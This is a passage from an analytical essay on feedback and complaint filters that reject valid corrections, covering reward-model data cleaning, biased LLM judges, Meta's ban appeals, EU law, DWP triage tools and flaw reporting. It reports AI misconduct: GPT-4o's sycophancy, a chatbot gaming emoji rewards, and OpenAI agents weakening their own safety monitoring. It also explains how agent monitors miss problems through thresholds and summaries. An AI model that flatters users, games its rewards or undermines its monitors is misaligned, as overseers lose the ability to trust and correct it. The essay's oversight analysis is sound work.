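Dropping the 100 comparisons makes the remaining labels perfectly accurate but also removes every correction. A reward model trained on the other 900 would have no example of a person rejecting a confident false answer that the old reward model scored highly. Label accuracy is a poor guide here because it rises whenever the discarded labels are wrong more often than the retained ones, even if most of the discarded labels are right.

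The result is worse if confident false answers sometimes fool people too. Suppose that in 30 of the 900 agreements, the person also chose a confident false answer. Before cleaning, the data contain 60 correct choices about such answers and 30 incorrect ones. Cleaning removes all 60 correct choices and keeps the 30 incorrect ones, yet overall accuracy rises from 93 to almost 97 percent.

Researchers have found biases like this in real reward models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models consistently favoured the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested the wording of answers. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters were also biased against hedged answers, so asking people to recheck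 the discarded comparisons might recover only some of the corrections.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, describes a check in which people examined comparisons that an automated filter had kept or reversed. When the filter was a single older reward model, people agreed with only 57 percent of the reversals, so the other 43 percent had apparently turned a good label into a bad one. When the filter combined two better reward models, people agreed with 92 percent. The check also served as an audit of the cleaning, and it suggested that the choice of filter strongly affected how often the cleaning introduced errors.

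### When a judge misses the improvement

Even if a complaint leads to a better answer, an LLM judge may prefer the old one. To test this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model insert errors into answers to 500 difficult questions. In one example, the altered command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Another model revised each faulty answer twice, once with feedback explaining the error and once without it. The researchers did the same with 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained.

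On the real conversations, the user's feedback helped both revising models fix the problem. The stronger model fixed it 89 percent of the time with the feedback and 70 percent without, and the weaker model 53 percent with and 26 percent without. Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback, it usually favoured the one made without feedback.

That could be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the error, so the researchers looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed it. For the stronger reviser, the judge chose the corrected answer in 55 percent of the artificial cases and 34 percent of the real ones. For the weaker reviser, the figures were 81 and 54 percent. In the remaining cases, the judge declared a tie or chose the answer that still contained the error.

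When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the inserted error, it chose the original at least 96 percent of the time. It did worse when the revisions also differed in tone and layout, and the researchers found signs that it rewarded changes in style over corrections to content.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Flash was worse at judging another model's revisions when it needed feedback to fix the problem itself. It picked the corrected answer 72 percent of the time for those problems, compared with 88 percent for problems it could fix unaided. The corrections a model cannot supply for itself are the most valuable for training, and a judge of similar ability is more likely to reject them.

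The 34 percent figure is less reliable than the others. An LLM that had read the feedback decided whether each revision had really fixed the user's problem. Its agreement with human checkers was 0.81 in the artificial cases but only 0.24 in the real conversations, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The artificial cases are therefore the better evidence, and even there the judge missed nearly half of the stronger reviser's corrections.

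Showing the judge the complaint may help. Liu and colleagues had a reward model compare answers written with and without a user's feedback. Given only the original question, the model scored the answer written with feedback higher 19 percent of the time. When it was also given the feedback, it did so 48 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues took their results as a sign that user feedback is a noisy basis for training. In one experiment, a model trained on answers that used the feedback scored 6.86 on a test with short questions, compared with 6.38 for a model trained on answers written from scratch. But on a test with longer, harder questions, the model trained with feedback scored 23.4, compared with 28.0 for the other. An LLM judge marked both tests, and it could have produced this pattern if it was least reliable on hard problems. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that a model that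 has learned to guess what users want but don't say may follow the harder test's clear instructions less closely. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers might hope to avoid shared errors by having a different company's model do the grading. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested how much this helps. They measured the similarity of two models by how often they gave the same answer, beyond what chance would produce:

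similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two unrelated models that each get 80 percent of four-option questions right would agree about 65 percent of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 80 percent of the time, their similarity is about 0.4. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

The researchers then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. More accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges, but the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. A large model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked 71 percent of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67 percent of those from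 a larger Meta model. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model had scored 41 percent and the Meta model 51 percent.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They warn that people may rely more on AI judges as errors become harder to spot, while the judges' errors are becoming more alike. The tested models are now about two years old, and the researchers did not establish that similarity itself causes judges to give higher marks.

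*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in other data. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate pairs agreed on wrong answers more often. The researchers then used one model's answers to grade the others. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because errors they shared with the grading model counted as correct. It also lowered the scores of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong on questions the grading model had got wrong. A complaint filter that relied on such a model's answers would reject every valid complaint about an error the model shared.

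Researchers disagree about whether judges also favour their own writing because it is their own. A judge may prefer answers from its own model family because they are better, a difficulty that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models evaluate sets of story requirements chosen from a common list. The judges did not favour their own selections when there were no labels showing who had made them. When the researchers added labels, judges raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of the others, even when the labels were false.

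That result suggests hiding the names of the models, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) finds that this does little for medical answers. The paper compared each judge's ranking of an answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer, and self-preference remained when names were hidden. Revealing which model had written the answer reduced this preference slightly. The two results may differ because ordinary answers carry traces of style and content that a list of story requirements lacks. Hiding names takes little effort and is worth doing, but it cannot remove a factual mistake that the judge and the model share.

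### When cleaning helps

Human comparisons contain many bad labels, and removing them often improves a model. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 ways of cleaning four collections of comparisons, each time training one model on the cleaned data and another on the original. The most consistent method used six public reward models and removed any comparison whose label most of them disagreed with. It raised the trained models' average scores on all four collections, for example from 6.00 to 7.29 on one and from 6.51 to 6.83 on another.

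On a collection about safety, removing the disputed comparisons raised the average score from 6.32 to 8.48, while reversing their labels cut it to 3.18. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the comparisons that the majority had rejected in another collection, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Reversing a label does not help when both answers are useless. Some of the rejected labels were correct.

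A single judge, GPT-4o, was less dependable. Removing the comparisons it disagreed with improved the average score on three collections but lowered it on the fourth, from 6.51 to 5.66. A committee helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three reward models each independently reject 20 percent of valid corrections, a majority will reject about 10 percent, but if they all reject the same ones, it will still reject 20 percent.

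Yeh and Li measured success with another reward model and an LLM judge, so any bias these shared with the committee would count as an improvement. They acknowledge that they could not calculate how many good comparisons each method had thrown away, because they had no known correct labels.

How well cleaning works also depends on the type of noise. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) tested this with artificial errors, so the researchers knew which labels were wrong. Filtering by confidence improved the model for two types of noise, even though it removed more than half of the data. It did not help with purely random errors, because it left the share of wrong labels unchanged. Filtering too aggressively made the model worse.

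Much apparent noise is disagreement between people who want different things. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-examined part of a well-known collection of comparisons. They attributed 28 percent of their annotators' disagreements to subjective questions, 29 percent to different criteria and 37 percent to different thresholds for the same criterion. Preferring a follow-up question to a direct answer is not an error, but if a filter removes minority choices as noise, the model will learn to ignore people with such preferences.

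Work at Meta suggests that developers can sometimes keep disputed labels with little loss of accuracy. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of answers. They then trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on every pair, using one randomly picked annotator's choice for each. Tested on unanimous pairs, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 70.9 and 71.0 percent. A second type of reward model gave a similar result. Nie and colleagues caution that they studied which answers people find engaging, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

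Removing labels makes most sense when most of the errors are in cases the filter can recognise, such as empty prompts, and when the filter relies on evidence that the model in training does not share. It is riskiest when a model filters out objections to its own behaviour. A developer can also keep the disputed labels and give them less weight, but a biased reward model would then still weaken the labels that correct it.

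### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Trusting user ratings too much can also produce a bad model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

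OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used feedback, its memory of users and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

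Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests generally looked good. So did a trial with a small number of users, which measured their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

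The training and the trial both used ratings from users, so the trial was not an independent check. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would do well in a trial that counted them, and people have little reason to complain about an answer that flatters them. The testers supplied a different kind of evidence, and OpenAI did not discard their reports unread, so this was not strictly a self-sealing filter. But OpenAI gave more weight to the user ratings, which favored the same error the model had learned.

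OpenAI noticed the problem within days by monitoring early use, including user feedback. It changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

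Meta had a similar problem when it used predictions of users' heart emoji reactions to train a model. Giving predicted hearts a small weight in training increased real ones by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight increased them by 28 percent but reduced helpfulness more. When this training went too far, the model began ending replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The predictor also penalised proper refusals of harmful requests, because users rarely reward a refusal. Han and colleagues tried filtering out the ratings responsible, but this helped only slightly, so they kept the data and used a separate safety reward to counteract those ratings.

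Comparing independent measures can reveal the problem earlier. For version 12 of Meta's character chatbots, a reward model based on user conversations preferred the new version's answers about 71 percent of the time, the highest rate up to that point. A reward model based on internal conversations preferred them only 44 percent of the time. In a live trial, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9 percent. Meta now treats a wide gap between the two reward models, or an unusually high score from either, as a warning.

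### How far the likeness to the government cases goes

Using a reward model to reject the comparisons that contradict it is similar to TennCare's lawyers checking an appeal against the record it disputed. But a rejected rating is weaker evidence of an error than a rejected appeal. Users praise chatbots for helping with harmful requests and rate them poorly for refusing, whereas few people appeal against a correct decision to give them benefits. And when two people prefer different answers, there may be no error for a full review to find.

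The harm also falls on different people. Carlissa Caudill went two months without treatment because TennCare closed her appeal. A user whose thumbs-down is filtered out usually loses much less, and is left with the same wrong answer as before. The greater harm is to everyone who later asks the same question, most of whom will never know that someone had already reported the mistake.

Developers can correct their filters far more easily than Michigan could reopen almost 63,000 fraud findings, so they have less excuse for never checking the labels they reject. As long as they keep the rejected data, they can run a new filter over it, ask people to recheck a few hundred examples, or train one model with the disputed labels and another without them. Privacy rules may limit how long they can store conversations, but they could set aside a sample to recheck before deleting the rest.

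Users whose feedback is filtered out have fewer ways to contest the decision than Robodebt claimants had. Terry Carney could rule on a Robodebt case because the claimant had a right to take it to a tribunal. A person who reports serious harm from a chatbot may reach the staff who sort incident reports, but someone whose ordinary rating is discarded is not told and cannot appeal. Outside researchers can study public collections of comparisons, as Yeh and Li did, but they need a company's permission to examine what it has removed from its own data.

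## Filters on complaints, incident reports and alerts about deployed AI

User feedback may improve the next version of a model, but the people who run an AI system also need to know what it is getting wrong today. They find out in three main ways: users complain or appeal, researchers report flaws, and automated monitors raise alerts about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages.

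| Channel | What goes in | What sorts it | What a person finally sees | Where a valid report is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals by users | An objection to a decision, such as an account ban | Software, staff or both | Often unclear | Someone or something closes the appeal without checking the decision |
| Flaw reports | A description of a fault, ideally with a way to reproduce it | Rules on scope, checks for duplicates, severity grades | The reports the team has time for | The team calls it out of scope, a duplicate or too minor |
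| Monitor alerts | A log of what an agent did | A suspicion score and a threshold | Often a summary of the log | The score is too low, or the summary omits the problem |

We have far more public evidence about some of these channels than others. Banned users have described their appeals in detail, and the curl project explains how it sorts reports. Companies publish little about what happens to monitor alerts, so we have to infer most of the risks there from the government cases.

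### Appeals against account bans

Camille Hanson and her husband teach English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta told her it had marked the accounts for deletion because she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026) retells her story from a New York Times investigation, and Notebookcheck's *Instagram* adds that Meta never told her which post broke the rules. Like TennCare's appellants, Hanson had to dispute a finding without knowing what it was based on.

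SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, describes how Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts that September. Within minutes of her appeal, Meta told her that the case was closed and that she could not appeal again. She could reach only chatbots, which could not help.

Nobody outside Meta knows how many of its bans are wrong. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, more than 500 people contacted the broadcaster about bans in 2025. Meta admitted wrongly banning some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. Yet it often reversed individual bans when the BBC asked about them. In October 2026 it banned the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and later apologised. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that critics accuse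 Meta of censorship because the bans often affect queer and progressive accounts.

These reversals show that Meta made mistakes it could recognise once a journalist drew attention to them. They don't show how often this happened, because reporters choose the most convincing cases. A petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals had more than 60,000 signatures by July 2026, but people could sign it without having been wrongly banned.

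It is also unclear how many appeals software decides alone. When Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely more on AI for moderation, it promised that humans would make the final decisions on appeals, according to InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026). The New York Times reported that AI was increasingly handling appeals as well as bans, and that Meta had since laid off thousands of employees, including some who did this work. One user alleges on the *Public Comments Portal* of the Oversight Board, the panel that reviews Meta's moderation, that an automated system answers every appeal with the same sentence. A rejection within minutes makes a careful human review unlikely, but an employee may still have been involved.

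Meta answers that its new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10 percent more violations. The Next Web (2026) also quotes Meta's reply that older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. Even if the percentages are right, they seem to describe the original decisions, not the appeals. Suppose staff wrongly ban 1,000 people, all of them appeal, and independent reviewers correct 80 percent of the mistakes. Then 200 people lose their accounts for good. The new tools would wrongly ban only 870 people, but if a similar model heard their appeals and corrected only 20 percent of the mistakes, 696 would lose their accounts for good.

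If Meta counts only the bans it reverses on appeal as mistakes, then rejecting more valid appeals would make its moderation look more accurate.

Meta's Oversight Board raised "due process concerns" about the bans in June 2026, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026). InternetUA reports that the board also criticised Meta's paid support service for failing to help banned customers recover their accounts. Meta does not have to follow the board's recommendations.

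### What the Digital Services Act requires

Users in the European Union have stronger rights under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Article 17 of the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, requires a platform to give reasons for a ban, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automation. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". The smallest companies are exempt.

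Article 20 forbids a platform from letting software ban someone and then letting software alone reject the appeal, but it does not specify how closely a person must review each case. A platform might argue that one employee who approves thousands of a program's recommendations a day is supervising the program, though a court might disagree. Michigan's experience suggests that such supervision would achieve little if staff apply the same rules to the same data as the program. A reviewer is more likely to find a mistaken ban by opening the post and reading the user's explanation than by reading only the program's verdict.

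Article 21 lets users take a rejected complaint to a certified body outside the company, such as User Rights in Berlin. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user pays little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees, but it does not have to restore the account. The decision still gives the platform an independent opinion on a complaint it rejected.

Article 15 also requires platforms to publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed, and the possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 24 adds the outcomes of disputes taken outside the platform. The number of reversals, like any count of upheld complaints, can't show how many complaints were wrongly rejected. The outcomes of outside disputes are more useful, although the people who pursue them may have unusually strong cases.

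The Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. Unlike with India's hidden labels, the platform must warn the person first and explain its policy in its terms. It must also consider what share of the person's complaints were unfounded, which protects someone who complains often but with good reason. But the platform itself decides which complaints were unfounded, so someone whose valid complaints it repeatedly rejects could end up with a bad record.

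Regulators can see patterns across many users. InternetUA reports that Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints under the Act in 2025, most often about account restrictions without adequate reasons, and opened 26 proceedings.

### Software that sorts letters to Britain's welfare department

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, receives about 25,000 letters and other documents a day that are not on its standard forms. They include complaints, changes of address and requests for help. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, published in November 2025, describes two AI tools that sort them.

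DWP scans each letter, converts it to text and removes personal details. The first tool then looks for signs of vulnerability under eight headings, such as suicide, domestic abuse and financial hardship. If it finds any, it adds the letter's reference number to a daily list. A team checks the list and passes cases to the relevant benefit's staff, who can open the original scan. The second tool gives the remaining letters one of nine labels, such as "change of address".

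Both tools use BART, a language model released by Facebook's researchers. BART can predict whether one sentence follows from another, so the software turns each heading into a statement about the letter and uses BART to estimate how likely the statement is to be true. It flags the letter if that estimate is high enough.

DWP gives no error rates. It tested the model on at least 15 artificial letters per heading, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed, and reports that the model "performed without failure". This is weak evidence even if the artificial letters were realistic, because a tool that misses one letter in ten would still have about a 21 percent chance of getting all 15 right. Real letters may also describe a crisis indirectly, or in handwriting that the scanner misreads.

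After launch, DWP staff reviewed the tool's output every day and adjusted its thresholds. DWP credits this with improving precision, the share of flagged letters that needed attention, which corresponds to the upheld rate. The detection rate corresponds to recall, the share of urgent letters that the tool flags. Staff can estimate recall only if they also read letters the tool did not flag.

A letter that the tools miss still goes through DWP's ordinary casework, and the tools do not close letters or decide anyone's benefits. The danger is that the letter will be delayed, and perhaps that staff will take it less seriously because it was not flagged. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

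DWP does publish error rates for a similar tool. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes software that scans about 2 million online messages a month from people on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. The software looks for certain words and phrases, gives each a weight, and calculates the probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's screen. In 2024, 15.3 percent of the messages it flagged were urgent (its precision), and it flagged 79.7 percent of all urgent messages (its recall).

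About 1 percent of the messages in the data used to build the tool were urgent. If that is also true of the 2 million messages a month, 20,000 are urgent. The tool would flag about 104,000 messages, including 16,000 of the urgent ones, and miss the other 4,000. Case managers would therefore see five or six false alarms for each urgent message flagged. That may be acceptable, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check and someone could die if an urgent message is missed.

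The true recall may be lower than 79.7 percent because the examples of urgent messages came from specialist staff who, under the previous system, had looked only at messages containing certain keywords. DWP acknowledges that its data may therefore count some urgent messages as non-urgent, which is another example of verification bias. If the old keywords had missed a fifth of urgent messages and the new tool missed all of those too, its recall would be about 64 percent.

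But DWP can correct this error over time, because case managers still read the messages that the tool does not flag. They can flag a message by hand, and DWP can use those flags to retrain the tool. A social media company whose software closes appeals before anyone reads them gets no such corrections.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

A researcher who reports a flaw usually wants the developer to change the system, unlike a user appealing a ban, who wants the account back. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 forms and channels for reporting flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and consulted 49 experts. They define a flaw as any condition or behaviour that could lead an AI system to breach a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects.

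Many reports are lost before anyone sorts them. Some AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Others could not tell which channel to use, because some channels accept only security vulnerabilities and others accept only incidents that have already caused harm. Google, for example, lists four kinds of attack that use a model's instructions, but its security programme accepts only three of them and sends reports about content elsewhere. One of OpenAI's reporting forms has seven fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has 53.

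A short form encourages people to report but may leave out information the developer needs. The same model may behave differently in an app, on a website or inside another company's product, yet most forms identify the model only by name. A developer who tests the wrong version could conclude that a real flaw does not exist. This is a plausible inference from the forms, but Longpre and colleagues did not measure how often developers wrongly close reports.

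A report that reaches one developer may never reach another whose model has the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Just as each Post Office adviser saw only a few of the similar calls, each company may treat a shared flaw as an isolated problem.

Their proposed remedy is FLARE-AI, a single form for reporting every kind of flaw. It builds on work Longpre and others published in 2025. Reporters state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which they must send to the proper authorities instead. Their answers determine the later questions, and only six fields are compulsory. Reporters can send the finished report to several developers and public databases at once.

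Accepting every report should reduce wrongful rejections at submission, but it also gives the recipients more to sort. If 100 people each send a report to 12 organisations, those organisations receive 1,200 copies in total. FLARE-AI produces reports in a standard format that software can group, which should make sorting easier. Security researchers tested early versions, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

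Public databases of AI incidents have filters too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news stories and explain why each counts as an incident or hazard. Because it relies on news stories, it will miss any incident that no journalist covered. One of its entries, *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), says that Meta falsely accused some of the people it banned of child exploitation.

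### Sorting by severity and duplication

Teams that receive flaw reports generally ask whether the flaw is real, whether they already know about it, and how much harm it could do. The curl project has had to do this under pressure.

Before curl's maintainers ended their bug bounty, they tried to keep out AI-written junk by judging the sender. According to LWN, Stenberg required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He also banned people who used AI, but they could open new accounts. By April almost every report showed signs of AI, including the good ones, and in May Willison quoted Stenberg's estimate that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. If the project had kept rejecting reports written with AI's help, it would have thrown away nearly all its valid ones.

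The maintainers grade each confirmed vulnerability as low, medium, high or critical, and treat anything less serious as an ordinary bug. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg writes that they could quickly place more than 90 percent of recent submissions below "high". Since 26 October 2026 they have asked people to report low and medium vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can comment on the grade. The maintainers will reconsider a grade if someone objects convincingly. Attackers can read these discussions too, a risk Stenberg accepts in order to share the work.

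Reporters can also appeal outside the project. MITRE helps run the CVE programme, the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In February 2026 someone asked it to overrule curl's decision that a fault involving an unusual form of web address was too unlikely to cause harm. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons and agreed with them in June. We can't infer much from one case about how often curl is wrong, but the possibility of appeal affects how it filters. The maintainers considered dismissing all low-severity reports but decided they could not, because someone else would list the real vulnerabilities anyway.

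A stricter standard can make reports look less accurate. In November, according to daniel.haxx.se, the project assessed 45 findings from an AI scanner and confirmed 11 percent as vulnerabilities. Thirty-six were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one was wrong in a way that would have created the vulnerability it described if the project had followed its advice. In April, the share of confirmed reports had been 15 or 16 percent. Stenberg thinks the scanner labeled bugs as vulnerabilities too readily, but notes that the project had also raised its requirements. If two of the 36 bugs would have counted as vulnerabilities in April, the scanner's rate under the April standard would have been 16 percent.

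Closing duplicate reports carries a different risk, because it can repeat an earlier mistake. If a team wrongly rejects a report and then closes nine other people's reports of the same flaw as duplicates, it has wrongly rejected ten reports but recorded only one rejected flaw. Nine more people finding the flaw independently is a good reason to look at it again, and suggests that an attacker could find it too.

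Severity is harder to judge for a chatbot than for a program like curl. A wrong tax deadline may cost one person a small fine, but the chatbot may give the same answer to a million people. Experts told Longpre and colleagues that ratings should distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society. If a team grades each report by what happened to the person who sent it, harm that is widespread but minor for each person may stay at the bottom of the team's list.

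### Monitoring and incident duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this reporting a legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide who gets public benefits, jobs or credit. The company that supplies such a system must keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale. The company must also report serious incidents to a national authority, usually within 15 days of learning of them. These incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and certain breaches of fundamental rights.

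The company must report an incident once it has established that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. It may learn of an incident from a complaint, so its complaint filter could determine whether the authority ever finds out. If a benefits system wrongly stops someone's payments and the company closes the complaint as user error, it may never investigate the cause. The deadline would not help, because the company would not know it had an incident to report. This is an inference from cases such as Horizon, not a documented failure under the Act.

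Another rule, on feedback loops, requires high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that their own biased outputs will distort the data they learn from. This would plainly cover a system that chooses which cases to investigate and then learns only from those cases. It is less clear whether the rule covers a complaint filter that people run separately from the system.

The EU has postponed much of this. Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. Most of the obligations in the Act's Chapter III, which contains the rule on feedback loops, now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, notes that some other high-risk systems have until 2028. The duties on monitoring and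 serious incidents are in a different chapter, so the new dates do not show when suppliers must start complying with them.

### Alerts about AI agents

An automated monitor, often a language model itself, reads an agent's log and sometimes its written reasoning. The log may contain thousands of commands. The monitor scores each session on how likely it is that something went wrong, and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Staff have to sort these alerts in much the same way as complaints, although the alerts come from inside the organisation.

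Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day, and 100 of them involve a real problem. With a low threshold, the monitor flags 80 of those 100, along with 1 percent of the harmless sessions. That makes about 1,080 alerts, of which 7 percent are real. If the staff have time to examine only 200 alerts, chosen at random, they will find about 15 problems. With a higher threshold, the monitor might flag 50 real problems and 150 harmless sessions, and the staff could examine every alert and find all 50.

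The higher threshold is clearly better for this team, which now finds 50 problems a day instead of 15. But the monitor misses 50 problems a day instead of 20, and the staff will never see them. They will see only that a quarter of their alerts are real, up from 7 percent. DWP's case managers read the messages below the threshold in the course of their work, but nobody reads the agent sessions below it because there are 100,000 sessions a day.

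To save time, a company may have a model summarise each alert, so the reviewer reads a paragraph instead of the log. The reviewer then depends on the model's selection of what is important. A summary that leaves out the crucial command would put the reviewer in the same position as TennCare's lawyers, who judged appeals partly from call centre notes. The company's records would still show that a person had reviewed the alert.

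The risk is greater if the monitor, the summariser and the agent are similar models. Suppose an agent deletes a folder called "old" because it assumes that nobody needs the files, but they are the only copy of a customer's accounts. A monitor built on the same model may make the same assumption and give the session a low score. If it raises an alert, the summary may describe the deletion as tidying up unused files. All three models would then have made the same mistake, without any of them trying to hide it. The research on correlated errors in the previous section makes this plausible, though it tested models on exam questions and written answers, not on logs. A simple rule that sends every deletion of customer data to a person would not depend on the models' judgement, but it would produce many more alerts.

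As with complaints, a fall in alerts could mean fewer problems or poorer detection. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

Companies can make the problem worse by adjusting a monitor based on which alerts reviewers dismiss. If reviewers close 40 alerts about deleted files because the summaries made the deletions sound harmless, engineers may raise the threshold for alerts about deletions. The next harmful deletion may then raise no alert, and the company will record only a drop in false alarms.

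## How to find the errors among rejected complaints

If engineers raise a monitor's threshold after reviewers dismiss its alerts, they can learn what the monitor now misses only if someone reads sessions that raised no alert. Similarly, with any self-sealing filter, an organisation has to examine some of what the filter rejects or find evidence about it from outside the filter.

### Drawing a random sample

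The agency in the two-worlds example closed 9,000 complaints in a year without knowing whether 60 or 3,460 of them were valid. To find out, it can have a computer pick 300 of them at random, then examine each one fully. This audit sample should contain about 2 valid complaints if the filter wrongly rejected 60, and about 115 if it rejected 3,460.

If the examiners find no valid complaints, the filter could still have made mistakes, but the agency can estimate an upper limit on how many. If 1 percent of the filter's rejections were wrong, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049). The agency can therefore be 95 percent confident that the filter wrongly rejected no more than about 90 complaints. When an audit finds no errors, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of complaints examined.

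The agency can then estimate the filter's detection rate by dividing the 540 complaints it upheld by the sum of those 540 and the wrongful rejections.

| Valid complaints found among 300 | Wrongful rejections among 9,000 (95% range) | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 90 | 86% or more |
| 2 | 7 to 215 | 72% to 99% |
| 115 | 2,950 to 3,950 | 12% to 15% |

The precision of the estimated percentage of errors depends on how many rejected complaints the examiners check, and hardly at all on how many the filter rejected. If an AI developer discards 9 million user ratings and examiners find no errors in 300 of them, the upper limit is still 1 percent. But 1 percent of 9 million is 90,000, so the developer might want a lower limit, and halving it takes twice as many examinations.

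Appeals are no substitute for a random sample. The American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that private insurers running Medicare plans for older Americans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these refusals and won 80.7 percent of the appeals, or about 380,000. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million, so the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 to 98 percent. In the plans that Americans buy under the Affordable Care Act, people appealed fewer than 1 percent of refused claims, and insurers upheld 66 percent of the refusals they reconsidered, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen refusals from either type of plan would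 reveal more about the cases nobody appealed.

A random sample can easily miss a rare fault. If one fault accounts for 30 of the 9,000 rejected complaints, a sample of 300 will contain one of them on average and has a 36 percent chance of containing none.

### Sampling some kinds more heavily

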